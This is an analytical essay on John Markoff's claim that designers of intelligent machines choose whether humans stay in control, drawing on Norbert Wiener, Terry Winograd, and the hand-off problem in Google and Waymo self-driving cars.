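# John Markoff on designers' responsibility for keeping humans in control of machines

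## What does Markoff say designers are responsible for?

John Markoff, an American journalist who wrote about technology for The New York Times for 28 years, says that the people who design intelligent machines choose whether humans keep a place in the systems around them, and are responsible for that choice. He makes this claim in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), a history of robotics and artificial intelligence. By "designers" he means the engineers, researchers and programmers who decide how a system works and what role people have in it.

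### Two laboratories

Markoff's claim starts from the history of two computer laboratories, which he recounts in *Two computer scientists, two visions* (2024). Both opened in the early 1960s with Pentagon money, on either side of Stanford University. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", founded one to build a machine with all the physical and mental abilities of a human, which he thought would take about ten years. Douglas Engelbart founded the other at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a think tank with many military contracts, to make people more capable. Engelbart invented the computer mouse, but his larger aim was a set of software tools that would help groups of scientists and engineers organise their work and think better together than any one of them could alone.

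Markoff treats the two men as founders of two traditions. He describes artificial intelligence (AI) as building machines that do what humans do and so can replace them. Intelligence augmentation (IA), Engelbart's phrase, means building machines that extend what humans can do. Human-computer interaction (HCI), the field of designing computers around the people who use them, grew out of IA. Markoff says the two communities hardly speak to each other.

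His favourite example is a young programmer, Bill Duvall, whose story Markoff tells in *The Transhuman Condition*, the excerpt from the book that Harper's Magazine ran in August 2015. Duvall dropped out of Berkeley in the 1960s and joined SRI, where he worked on Shakey, the first mobile robot meant to be truly autonomous, deciding and acting without a person's approval of each step. Shakey was a six-foot stack of sensors and motors on wheels. It would stand still for minutes computing its next move, move a little, and often break down or drain its batteries. Down the hall, Engelbart's group was building its own system, NLS, which Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, dismissed as a glorified word processor. Duvall preferred NLS to the robot and joined Engelbart's group. On 29 October 1969 he connected NLS to a computer in Los Angeles, the first link over the network that became the internet.

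Shakey and NLS were both SRI projects, so Duvall moved from one to the other without changing employers, and he never worked in McCarthy's laboratory. His move suits Markoff's purpose fairly well because it shows people with the same training and the same employer building toward opposite ends. It works less well as an example of a moral choice. Duvall left Shakey because the robot disappointed him and NLS excited him, and nothing in Markoff's account suggests that he was worried about what robots would do to people.

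### The argument

Markoff is a reporter, and he scatters his case over anecdotes and interview answers. Laid out in order, it comes to roughly this:

1. People design intelligent machines. The machines do not design themselves.
2. The same techniques can replace a person or assist one.
3. Replacing the person often costs less or performs better, so a designer who looks only at cost and performance will do it.
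4. The systems that result reshape the society that uses them.
5. Designers therefore make an ethical choice when they give people a role or take it away, and they have to own that choice.

Markoff starts by rejecting the way people in Silicon Valley talk about technology, as though it evolved by itself. In a public conversation in Seattle in 2015, he told Todd Bishop of the news site GeekWire that machines are not designing themselves and would not do so "in our lifetime". The relationship people will have with them, he said, is "a designer's choice". His premise that machines don't design themselves is a factual claim about a limited period, and if they came to do much of the designing, the rest of his argument would need to be reworked.

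The same techniques can be used to replace people or to help them. Shakey's designers developed a method for finding the shortest path between two points so that a robot could move around without a human driver. Markoff notes that the mapping software in phones and cars, which helps human drivers, relies on techniques the Shakey team developed. Google has also done both. Its search engine pooled millions of human judgments about which pages were worth reading and gave people the results. Markoff considers it perhaps the most powerful augmentation in history, but he considers Google's driverless car pure AI.

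In Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), Markoff calls it a paradox that the technologies that extend people's abilities can also displace them. In 2010, for example, he reported on software that reads legal documents better than the $35-an-hour paralegals and $400-an-hour attorneys who used to read them. The software augments the lawyer who runs it, but the people who used to do the reading have lost that work. A designer can therefore choose intelligence augmentation (IA) over AI in good faith and still put people out of work, and a good part of the argument's appeal depends on overlooking this. Markoff told the psychologist David Van Nuys, in *The Social and Psychological Impact of AI and Robotics*, that he did not claim to have an answer to the puzzle, only that the answer lay in human design.

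Markoff writes that it is becoming possible, and "rational" (his quotation marks), to design humans out of systems for reasons of price and performance. In September 2015 he asked on PBS NewsHour why a purely capitalist system would not take the human out, if cost is all that counts. He means the question to have an answer, one that has to come from considerations other than cost.

Markoff (2015), in *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, an essay for the website Edge, draws on the economist Thorstein Veblen to support the claim that designers reshape society. In *The Engineers and the Price System*, Veblen predicted that political power would pass to engineers because only they understood the machinery on which the industrial economy ran. Markoff concedes that this did not happen, but suggests that Veblen may have just been early, and that the mathematician Norbert Wiener's later warnings about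 automation may yet prove Veblen right.

Veblen is an odd choice to support Markoff's argument, because the engineers of Veblen's day had the knowledge and did not get the power. That is some evidence that knowing how a system works is separate from deciding what it is for. Markoff expects a different result now because computers reach much further into everyday life than factory machinery ever did. That may be so, but it shows that the systems have influence, not whether engineers or their employers control that influence. Still, Markoff does not need all of Veblen's claim. He needs designers to have some real say over how people will use what they build, which is much less than political power.

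The list is missing a premise, because the large effects of designers' choices don't by themselves establish what designers owe anyone. The argument needs a principle such as that anyone who can foresee that a choice will affect other people, and could choose otherwise, must be able to justify the choice to them. Markoff never states this principle, but most people would accept it. It also explains why he spends so much effort on the idea that the future is open, since people with no alternative have nothing to justify.

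### The engineers who would rather not think about it

Markoff complains that many designers do not see themselves as making a choice. In WJCT's *How Close Are We Really To A Robot-Run Society?*, a set of highlights from a radio interview, he says that people who build these machines decide whether to leave humans in or out "sometimes knowingly and sometimes unknowingly". His best-known example is an engineer working on next-generation robots, whom he asked how automation affects people. The engineer answered, "You can't think about that," and said you just had to do your best to improve the world for humanity as a whole.

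One unnamed engineer is weak evidence about a profession. The engineer's answer also takes an ethical position, though a crude one, that aggregate benefits to humanity settle the matter and nobody needs to consider the particular people who lose. Markoff should object that this position is a bad one, instead of treating it as a failure to answer.

His other evidence is mixed. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who in 1994 retold a story in which Minsky promises to make machines intelligent and conscious, and Engelbart asks what he is going to do for the people. Kelly sided with Minsky, writing that people would survive and that the real question was what to do for the machines. So one camp had thought about the choice and reached the opposite conclusion from Markoff's. But Markoff also told Robohub that about half of the AI field feels strongly that its techniques should keep humans in the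 loop, meaning that a person takes part in what the machine decides or can overrule it. He named several well-known AI researchers who regard Engelbart as their hero. If his estimate is roughly right, "AI" and "IA" describe aims that divide a single field, and the picture of two tribes is too simple.

At the end of the Harper's excerpt, Markoff says it would be "truly remarkable" if a Silicon Valley company turned down a profitable technology on ethical grounds. He argues that companies decide based on profitability and efficiency, and that "a new moral calculus" is needed. He does not say what the calculus should include or how to weigh human involvement against money.

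### What he asks designers to do

When Roberto Zicari (2016), in *Machines of Loving Grace. Interview with John Markoff*, asked what ethical responsibilities designers have, Markoff replied that the most important thing was for designers to acknowledge that they have some. This acknowledgement matters if many designers are choosing unknowingly, since people cannot weigh a choice they have not noticed making. He added that it had been spreading among AI and robotics designers for about five years.

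Markoff also wants designers to stop excusing themselves as cogs in a wheel. In *Rise of the Robots*, an interview for the magazine of Whitman College, where he studied, he attacks this attitude in Silicon Valley as a "crank-turning mentality". He contrasts it with "How to NOT Build a Terminator", a talk that the roboticist Ron Arkin gave to some 200 colleagues at a conference on humanoid robots in Atlanta in October 2013. Markoff (2013) covered the discussion for the Times in *Already Anticipating ‘Terminator’ Ethics*. He took from Arkin that designers do not work in a vacuum and that ethics belongs in the design process.

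According to Xavier Symons, in *Wanted*, Arkin told the audience that anyone who would like a Terminator should carry on as before, because they were already making its component technologies, and that their work might be used in ways they had not fully envisioned. Gill Pratt of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, agreed. He said that a health-care robot needs even more autonomy than a disaster-response robot, and that because dual use is everywhere, "it really doesn't matter" which of them a designer has in mind. Pratt's remark is awkward for Markoff because a designer can give people a role in one product but has much less control over what somebody else does with the parts.

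Markoff's third request concerns the relationship between person and machine, and it draws on the computer scientist Alan Kay. Markoff had asked him whether machines would be our slaves, our masters or our partners, and Kay said that this was a design question. Kay also sent him back to Hegel's account of master and slave, in which owning a slave dehumanises the master as well. Markoff therefore advises designers in the Edge essay to aim for "colleagues rather than servants", and says a program should behave like a musical accompanist. The accompanist is the better comparison, because a colleague might well take over half of one's thinking, while an accompanist leaves the soloist playing.

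### Three ways of keeping humans in

"Designing humans in" covers at least three different things in Markoff's writing, and he slides between them.

Markoff does not insist that designers preserve jobs, although most readers in 2015 were worried about losing them. When he described people disappearing from warehouses, he said this was perhaps not a bad thing if society could find them something else meaningful to do. He speaks warmly of a San Francisco start-up that planned to automate hamburger cooking, keep one human "concierge" in each shop, and support that person's education so that they could leave for better work after two years.

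When Markoff discusses weapons, he is concerned with people keeping a say in decisions, not keeping their jobs. He told Van Nuys that a Predator drone mission may involve 150 to 170 people, including lawyers who oversee the decision to kill. He contrasted this with an anti-ship missile then in development. A human would choose its target, but the missile would fly the last 300 miles without human contact and find the target by itself.

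The last responsibility is to preserve people's ability to think for themselves. Markoff gives the example of the Romans, who let their Greek slaves do their thinking until, he says, those in power could no longer think independently. He also cites growing evidence that people who rely on GPS for directions get worse at remembering and reasoning about space. He has similar worries about a generation that looks to its phones for advice on where to eat and even whom to marry.

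People often keep their jobs without keeping control or skill. Markoff visited a grocery warehouse in upstate New York where, in one half, workers with forklifts and headsets fetched what a central computer told them to. They had jobs but little say in how they worked. A driver who follows GPS still makes every turn and can overrule the device at any time, but slowly loses the skill of finding the way. A designer who wants to "keep humans in" therefore has to ask whether jobs, control or skill is at stake, because a measure that protects one may not protect the others. By Markoff's account, Toyota protected all three when it put skilled workers back on automated production lines. But it had a commercial reason to do so, because a fully automated line does not improve, while people who know the process suggest better ways to run it.

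### Cause, blame and liability

"Responsible" can mean that designers cause an outcome, that they are morally accountable for it, or that they are legally liable for it.

Markoff makes his strongest causal claim in the Zicari interview, where he says that system designers "are the ones who will decide" what the impact will be. His own reporting makes this hard to believe as stated, because the designers of cash machines did not decide how bank jobs would change. He told Van Nuys that cash machines did not reduce the number of tellers, because cheaper computing and telecommunications let banks open branches everywhere; the people who lost their jobs were the back-office staff who moved cheques.

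Designers can contribute to an outcome without being to blame for it. Markoff showed the Seattle audience a robot that unloads boxes from trucks. A human moves a box about every six seconds, while the robot took four and its makers hoped to get it down to two. A cheap sensor from Microsoft's Xbox made this possible. If truck loaders lose their jobs, the sensor's developers are part of the cause, but it would be strange to hold them morally responsible for something they had no reason to expect. The robot's builders, however, knew what it was for, so they do have to justify building it.

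Markoff mostly treats legal liability as a separate matter. He lists it among the unsolved obstacles to driverless vehicles, and he told Zicari that governments can and should regulate AI where human safety is at stake. On who is responsible when people hand a decision to a machine, he borrowed the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that designers risk abdicating their ethical responsibility without a human in the loop. That view is a reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't settle who is to blame when no person is involved.

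### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers adopted Markoff's division between AI and IA without much argument. The physicist Sidney Perkowitz (2016), in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, thought that the option of enhancing people made it less likely that digital intelligences would dominate them. A reviewer for Inside Higher Ed applied the division to education, where some people want technology to reach more students with fewer teachers and others want it to strengthen the bond between teachers and students. Kirkus Reviews found *Machines of Loving Grace* too biographical and complained that Markoff acknowledged that profound job losses were likely but didn't fully explore them.

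The earliest and sharpest criticism came in June from Publishers Weekly's review, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), which said that the book's hopeful emphasis on engineers' decisions could seem "muddled and evasive" because the advances it described were clearly intended to eliminate human labour. This objection doesn't refute Markoff's main thesis, since an engineer who sets out to remove people has made a choice. But it weakens the hope he attaches to that thesis, because some designers will acknowledge the choice and still make it. Paula Novash's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015) cited the engineer who said that you can't think about that, and concluded more broadly than Markoff that society as a whole should think about it, and soon.

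## What does he take from Norbert Wiener and Terry Winograd?

Markoff draws on a warning by Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), about what automation could do to people. He uses Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, as an example of a designer who changed course. Wiener's warning is a good one, but he expected much less from designers than Markoff does. Winograd changed course largely because of what he believed machines could not do, which is a different reason from a duty to keep people in control.

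### An essay lost for 64 years

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature somebody set, and corrects the difference. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on a control system for anti-aircraft guns, which had to predict where a dodging pilot would be when the shell arrived. The army chose a simpler system that would be ready sooner, according to a review of a Wiener biography in The New York Review of Books.

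In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of The New York Times, asked Wiener to describe what the "ultimate machine age" would be like. Markoff (2013) recounts in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* that Markel disliked the draft and Wiener rewrote it. The paper had kept no copy of the first draft, so an editor asked for it again, hoping to combine the two. Wiener, who was in Mexico by then, thought that getting the draft out of his office would annoy too many people, so he abandoned the article. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar researching the philosopher Karl Popper, came across the second draft in MIT's archives in December 2012, and Markoff presented excerpts in the Times the following May. MIT's scan of Wiener's *The Machine Age* (1949) is labeled "version 3", so there may have been one more draft than Markoff mentions.

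### What Wiener warned about

In the excerpts that Markoff published, Wiener begins by claiming that the new machines tend to replace human judgment "on all levels but a fairly high one", whereas older machines replaced muscle. He meant judgment that was already routine, and was not claiming that computers think. A person doing sums on paper, he argues, already follows rigid, memorised rules. A desk calculator takes over those rules, and an electronic computer follows far more of them, far faster.

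Wiener goes on to describe a factory with almost no employees. Thermometers and photoelectric cells send readings to a computer, the computer heats a boiler or lets chemicals into a tank, and more gauges send back the results so that it can correct them. People still write the program (Wiener calls this "taping"), although the machine may revise it based on experience. He thought people could mechanise anything they could do in a clear and intelligible way.

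Wiener warned that such machines could make a routine factory worker "not worth hiring at any price". If factories went on valuing people as they did in 1949, the result would be "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". This is mostly a claim about society, because a designer who leaves some jobs in one factory still can't decide what becomes of people whose labour nobody wants to buy.

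Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, makes the same argument at greater length. He wrote that no labourer with a pick and shovel can live on pay low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and he expected computers to replace people in routine decisions as the steam shovel had replaced them in digging. Like Markoff, he objected to judging the machines by the money they save. But his remedy was a society based on values other than buying and selling, and he took his case to the labour unions. One or two senior people in the CIO, an American union federation, were sympathetic and agreed that union officials knew how to handle disputes over wages and conditions but were unprepared for anything larger.

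In *The Machine Age*, Wiener writes that machines will do what we ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Whoever sets a system's goal therefore has to consider the ways the system might achieve it. Designers share this responsibility with the customers who order the systems.

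Wiener's other claim is that every degree of independence people give a learning machine "is a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". This is the closest he comes to Markoff's subject. Someone grants each degree of independence, so someone can be held responsible for it. But the claim is also a problem for Markoff, because the designer of a learning machine decides how much independence to give it without deciding what it will do with it.

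Wiener ends by telling humanity that it can be humble and live well with the machines' help, or "be arrogant and die". Markoff closed a later talk, *Second Thoughts on Autonomy*, with this line. It gives engineers little practical guidance, unless humility means checking one's own goals and giving machines independence sparingly.

### The refusal of 1947

Two years before the essay, Wiener had taken responsibility for how his own work might be used. A researcher working on controlled missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a paper he had written for a government committee during the war. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly. He argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information is "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately,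 and that spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that someone would use it. Since he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, he had to take "a serious responsibility" for whom he told about his ideas.

That is close to the premise missing from Markoff's argument, a duty to justify foreseeable effects on other people. Wiener also knew that his refusal would not stop anyone, since the researcher could get the paper from the government, and he called his own protest *pro forma*. He published the letter so that other scientists could make up their minds before they received a similar request.

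Wiener is gloomier in the passage from *Cybernetics*, which he wrote in the same year. He wrote that the people who had built the new science did not "even have the choice of suppressing" it, because holding back would only leave its development to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He thought the best they could do was help a large public understand what was coming and work in fields remote from war and exploitation, such as physiology. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh the harm, but he called this "a very slight hope".

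Wiener thought that a scientist could and should refuse to take part, but that society would determine the outcome. Markoff calls the outcome a designer's choice. He could reply that Wiener considered only whether to develop a technology, not how, and that designers have more room for choice in how they develop it. I think he would be right that this room exists, but he would be adding a point that Wiener's warning doesn't contain.

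### Why McCarthy avoided Wiener

In a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy (1988) wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback, which works with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

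McCarthy's remark doesn't show that AI researchers dropped Wiener's warnings along with his vocabulary. His complaint was technical, though he was also somewhat reluctant to deal with Wiener personally, and he did not mention ethics. The complaint was a little unfair, since Wiener had written a memorandum in 1940 explaining why computers should be digital, according to The New York Review of Books. Still, the new name allowed people to take up the subject without engaging with Wiener's work. Winograd, for example, came to the subject as a student in Colorado after reading some of Marvin Minsky's writings, which he found fascinating.

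### A program that seemed to understand

Winograd wrote SHRDLU, the program that made his name, at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A person typed English sentences about coloured blocks, pyramids and boxes on a simulated tabletop. SHRDLU analysed the grammar, worked out which objects the sentence referred to, planned the moves, and carried them out with a simulated arm. It could also explain why it had made each move. Markoff describes it as a software robot, which is fair if the term doesn't imply hardware. In Vendelø (2002), *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*, Winograd says that nobody ever connected a real arm to his work.

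Lawrence Fisher reproduces a conversation with SHRDLU in strategy+business' *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017). When told to grasp "the pyramid", SHRDLU replied that it did not understand which pyramid the person meant. The program worked out what "it" referred to in the next command, and when asked whether the table could pick up blocks, it answered no. Most people who used computers at the time still fed them punched cards and waited for printouts, so the exchange looked a lot like understanding.

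SHRDLU's success misled people because the program had complete knowledge of a world with almost nothing in it. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert called such domains "micro worlds" and expected that a computer with enough memory and processing power could understand them all. But ordinary conversation depends on a lot of background knowledge that nobody had written down. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that AI programs failed on simple children's stories because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Ben Shneiderman told strategy+business that SHRDLU had "the illusion of broader capabilities", and Winograd now accepts the criticism as perfectly legitimate.

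### Why Winograd left AI

In Markoff's account, Winograd joined a small group of AI researchers in the 1980s who held seminars at Berkeley with Dreyfus and another philosopher, John Searle. The philosophers persuaded him that there were limits to what intelligent machines could do. He left the field "in part" because of his changing views, and Markoff elsewhere calls him "the first high-profile deserter from the world of AI".

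In his own account, Winograd gives more weight to Fernando Flores, whom Markoff leaves out of the Harper's excerpt. Flores had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile and spent three years in prison after the 1973 coup. Amnesty International helped free him. Chile would release him only if he had a job abroad, so two Stanford professors found him one in computer science. Winograd told Vendelø that Flores handed him a book on the philosophy of science, and that the conversations that followed grew into a paper, then a monograph, then a book. The two went together to the Berkeley meetings, which strategy+business describes as informal lunches where nobody tried to convert anyone.

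The book, *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), attacks the assumption that understanding consists of forming symbols that represent the world and manipulating them by rules. Winograd and Flores took from Martin Heidegger the idea that people are already involved in the world before they represent it. Someone hammering a nail well, for example, does not think about the hammer. They took from the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana the view that cognition is part of living, and from Searle the theory that people use language largely to do things, such as make requests and offers. A program that only manipulates symbols is not involved in the world in this way and cannot commit itself to anything. They concluded that "one cannot construct machines that either exhibit or successfully model intelligent behavior", and that designers should build tools for people to act with.

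Their own attempt was the Coordinator, office software that made people label each message, for example as a request or an offer. The writer Evgeny Morozov recalls in an essay for Boston Review (2024) that some critics said it strengthened managers' control over staff. Winograd says it was meant to make people's commitments to each other explicit. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that a tool can keep people central to the work while giving them less say over it.

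Winograd moved to HCI gradually. He told Vendelø that for about five years he had no label for his work, and that he needed something more concrete than philosophy to offer computer science graduate students. He also felt that he had always been doing HCI without realising it, because he had worked on language partly to make computers easier to use. He helped create Stanford's HCI programme in 1991.

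None of this sounds much like a crisis of conscience, but Winograd also told Vendelø that he and Minsky differed over values. In his view, Minsky pursued higher intelligence as a value in itself. Winograd called himself a "political, social oriented kind of person" for whom other human values came first. The ethical side of Markoff's story therefore has a basis in Winograd's own account, though Markoff gives it more prominence than Winograd does.

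Winograd acted more clearly on a sense of professional duty when he helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) and served as its national president from 1987 to 1990. The group grew out of fear of nuclear war, and its main target became the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence plan, which Winograd thought rested on false assumptions about computing. Vendelø asked him whether CPSR had any connection with his decision to leave AI. "No, the two issues are really separate," he answered, explaining that CPSR was political and never dealt with whether the theory of AI was right or wrong. Winograd's work with CPSR would give Markoff a better example of a designer's responsibility than his change of field, and it is closer to what Wiener did in 1947.

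### Larry Page and PageRank

Winograd's most consequential student was Larry Page, who co-founded Google. Page brought him at least ten ideas for a dissertation, including self-driving cars, and then proposed to download the whole web and keep only the links. Winograd told him to try it, although he did not see how it would become a dissertation, and it never did. Markoff correctly says that Winograd steered Page toward search and away from more far-fetched technologies, but strategy+business gives a practical reason for passing over the cars, which were beyond a graduate student's means. Page said he chose Winograd as his adviser because Winograd cared about human-computer interaction when hardly anyone else seemed to, but nothing suggests that either of them preferred search because it kept humans involved.

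PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine, ranked a page partly by the links other sites made to it, much as academics judge a paper by how often others cite it. People had made those links for their own reasons, and each link reflected a judgment that a page was worth visiting. Markoff considers PageRank augmentation because it pooled these judgments, and users still decided for themselves what to read. He also describes an unstated social contract in which Google gave society its own knowledge back in searchable form and kept the right to make money from it. Some critics said Google was siphoning intellectual labour from people who did not know they were supplying it.

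I find the augmentation reading persuasive, but only because the user goes on to read the results. Pooling human judgments is not enough, since a chatbot trained on people's writing also draws on them, yet it can answer a question without anyone reading the pages.

Markoff says that after search, Google "yo-yoed" between the two traditions, with Google Glass on the side of augmentation and the driverless car on the other. Winograd worked at Google during a sabbatical, on projects that included the future Gmail, and hundreds of his former students followed him there. He believes that many of them absorbed his view that technology should work for and with people. If he is right, Google built both kinds of system even though it had a human-centred adviser, a co-founder who admired him and many like-minded staff.

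### Limits and duties

Markoff is interested in the designer's duty when a machine could do a job well and cheaply, and the designer has to decide whether to keep a person in it anyway. If the machine can't do the job, keeping a person in it is ordinary good engineering. A designer who left AI only because he thought it would fail would have good reason to go back once it worked.

AI now works, at least well enough to refute Winograd's 1986 claim about intelligent behaviour. Morozov, who cannot program, writes in Boston Review that he made a language-learning app in less than an afternoon because ChatGPT wrote the code. Winograd had softened his position long before, telling Vendelø in February 2000 that thinking was a purely mechanical process. He saw no ultimate limits to AI, though he expected it to take much longer than its advocates did. He also predicted that programs would succeed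 through statistics and processing power, without thinking like people.

Winograd stayed in human-computer interaction even after he stopped believing that machine intelligence was impossible. His continued preference for building tools for people is therefore better evidence for Markoff's argument than his original departure from AI. It isn't conclusive, since he also thought that the basic science was missing and that a young scientist would do better in biology.

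AI's limits can also be connected to designers' responsibility. Winograd (1991), in *Thinking machines*, compared AI's kind of intelligence to bureaucracy. A bureaucracy applies rules without regard to the particular person, and a machine that does the same can harm people while working as intended. By 2017 he was describing the problem much as Markoff would. He told strategy+business he worried that people were choosing to hand control to systems without human judgment because it was more efficient. His example was an algorithm that decides who gets a loan, with no "person in the loop".

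### What Winograd thinks now

Morozov's essay opened a Boston Review forum called "The AI We Deserve". He argued that military and corporate demand for efficiency had narrowed AI to problem-solving, and imagined a more playful alternative. In *Machines of Caring Grace*, Winograd (2024) replied that Morozov had left out care. "Care is not a form of intelligence," he wrote, and a world full of uncaring playful machines would be no better than one full of uncaring efficient ones. He quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn", and said this was equally true of today's language models. He thought the goal should be Engelbart's, to augment human intelligence and support the ways people deal with each other.

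This gives Winograd a firmer reason to keep people involved than he had in 1986, because a machine can become very capable without caring about anyone. It also gives designers a test. Winograd told The Almanac, a local newspaper, that AI should not be used where human care is what really matters. The test will not settle every case. Bureaucracies exclude personal judgment on purpose, as Winograd says, and a loan applicant may be glad of that if the loan officer dislikes them. But the test is more definite than Markoff's call for a new moral calculus.

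Winograd disagrees with Markoff about who decides whether AI replaces jobs, improves them or degrades them. He told The Almanac that this is "an economic and business decision" and that the political and economic system, not the technology, determines the direction. In the Boston Review he doubted that either corporations or present governments could be trusted with AI, and he had no political project to offer in their place.

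Winograd doesn't excuse individuals from responsibility. In *What's up with AI*, a talk for the Topos Institute, Winograd (2025) lists "abandoning responsibility" among his present concerns. His terse slides quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who heard colleagues justify their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't, and called that reason "morally bankrupt".

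## Can designers keep people in control, and will their employers let them?

A designer can accept everything Markoff asks and still fail to keep people in control, because the person in the loop may be unable to control the machine, or the designer's employer may not want a person there. Markoff has reported on both problems, and his best example of the first comes from self-driving cars.

### The hand-off problem

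Google's early self-driving cars carried professional drivers who watched over the software. The company then began lending the cars to employees for their commutes and recording what they did. Markoff told Bishop that Google saw a lot of distracted behaviour, including people falling asleep. Such distraction leads to what engineers call the hand-off problem. A car that copes with most situations will eventually meet one it can't handle and have to give control back to a person, and someone who is asleep or playing World of Warcraft won't take the wheel in a quarter of a second.

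In Markoff's *Robot Cars Can't Count on Us in an Emergency* (2017), two former Google engineers said that employees had climbed into the back seat and out of an open window while the car was moving. The article also ran as Arkansas Online's *Robot cars can't count on people* (2017), in which a company spokesman disputed this account but said that "egregious" acts, and behaviour such as rummaging in the back seat for a laptop, had helped end the experiment. CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep* reports that the company's chief executive later confirmed that testers had fallen asleep. It dates the tests to 2013 and gives speeds of up to 56 miles an hour. Markoff also cited Stanford research in which most drivers who were playing a phone game needed more than five seconds to regain control of the car. At 56 miles an hour,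 a car travels about 125 metres in five seconds.

Telling drivers to pay attention doesn't solve the problem, because they have less reason to watch the car as the software improves and needs their help less often. John Leonard, an engineering professor at MIT, told Markoff that the idea of a human as a reliable backup "is a fallacy".

David Autor, an economist at MIT, and James Manyika, an executive at Google, describe the same difficulty in aviation in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025). In June 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze over, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The pilots were startled, out of practice at flying by hand, and facing at least nineteen warning and caution messages. They stalled a plane that was still perfectly able to fly, and it crashed.

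### Two ways out

Google responded by removing the human driver. Its next prototype had no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Google's *Just press go* said this was "because they don't need them". Markoff described a car with a soft foam front and a top speed of 25 miles an hour, so that it probably wouldn't kill a pedestrian it hit.

In September 2015, Toyota instead promised $50 million for research at Stanford and MIT on a car that would act as a "guardian angel" to a human driver, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Toyota invests $50 million to develop smarter human-driven car* (2015). Gill Pratt, who had left DARPA to lead the work, said the system usually does nothing "unless you are about to do something dumb". Markoff thought this was the more realistic design and an example of intelligence augmentation.

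Toyota's plan is also the best reply to the hand-off problem. The problem arises when a person supervises a machine, so a designer can avoid it by having the machine supervise the person. The driver is already driving, so nobody has to refocus and take over. Autor and Manyika give a similar example, the head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with these displays than when automatic systems land the plane.

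But a guardian angel doesn't leave the driver in full control. Markoff said that when the driver makes a mistake, the system will "make the car do the right thing". The driver keeps the skill and most of the decisions, but can't overrule the machine in an emergency, as a human in the loop usually can.

### A forecast of zero

Bishop, who had a four-year-old daughter, asked Markoff in 2015 how likely she was to be driving or riding in a fully autonomous vehicle twelve years later. "This is controversial but my sense is zero," Markoff answered. He mentioned the many unusual situations the software would have to handle, as well as regulation and liability.

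The forecast's twelve years end in 2027, but it has already failed. Bishop's daughter would now be about 15. In September 2026 Waymo, as Google's car project is now called, began letting 13- to 17-year-olds hail driverless cars in Nashville, as it already did in Phoenix. Waymo says that anyone with its app can hail a driverless car in more than ten cities. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that September.

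Markoff did allow that Google's car might work on a campus or in a retirement community, and perhaps in a city centre at low speed. Waymo's cars still operate only in areas the company has chosen, and no car can yet drive itself under all conditions. But Bishop had asked about riding in a self-driving car, and a service covers 50 square miles of Nashville, a much larger area than a campus.

In 2015 Toyota said it was not interested in fully autonomous cars, but in April 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement with Waymo to explore building an autonomous vehicle platform together and improving the technology in cars that people own (Waymo, 2025).

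### When the machine is safer alone

In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, published an independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that, per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, with 64 crashes, and the researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported.

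Waymo's own figures cover 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company has an interest in the result, but its figure for injuries is very close to the institute's.

These averages can hide alarming failures. On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over cars that passed school buses while the buses' red lights were flashing. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix. In Austin, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in January, after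 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Still, the overall record creates a conflict for Markoff between the duty to protect people and the duty to keep them in control. If a car injures far fewer people without a human driver, a designer who insists on one accepts more injuries. Drivers might accept that risk for themselves, but pedestrians and cyclists have no choice.

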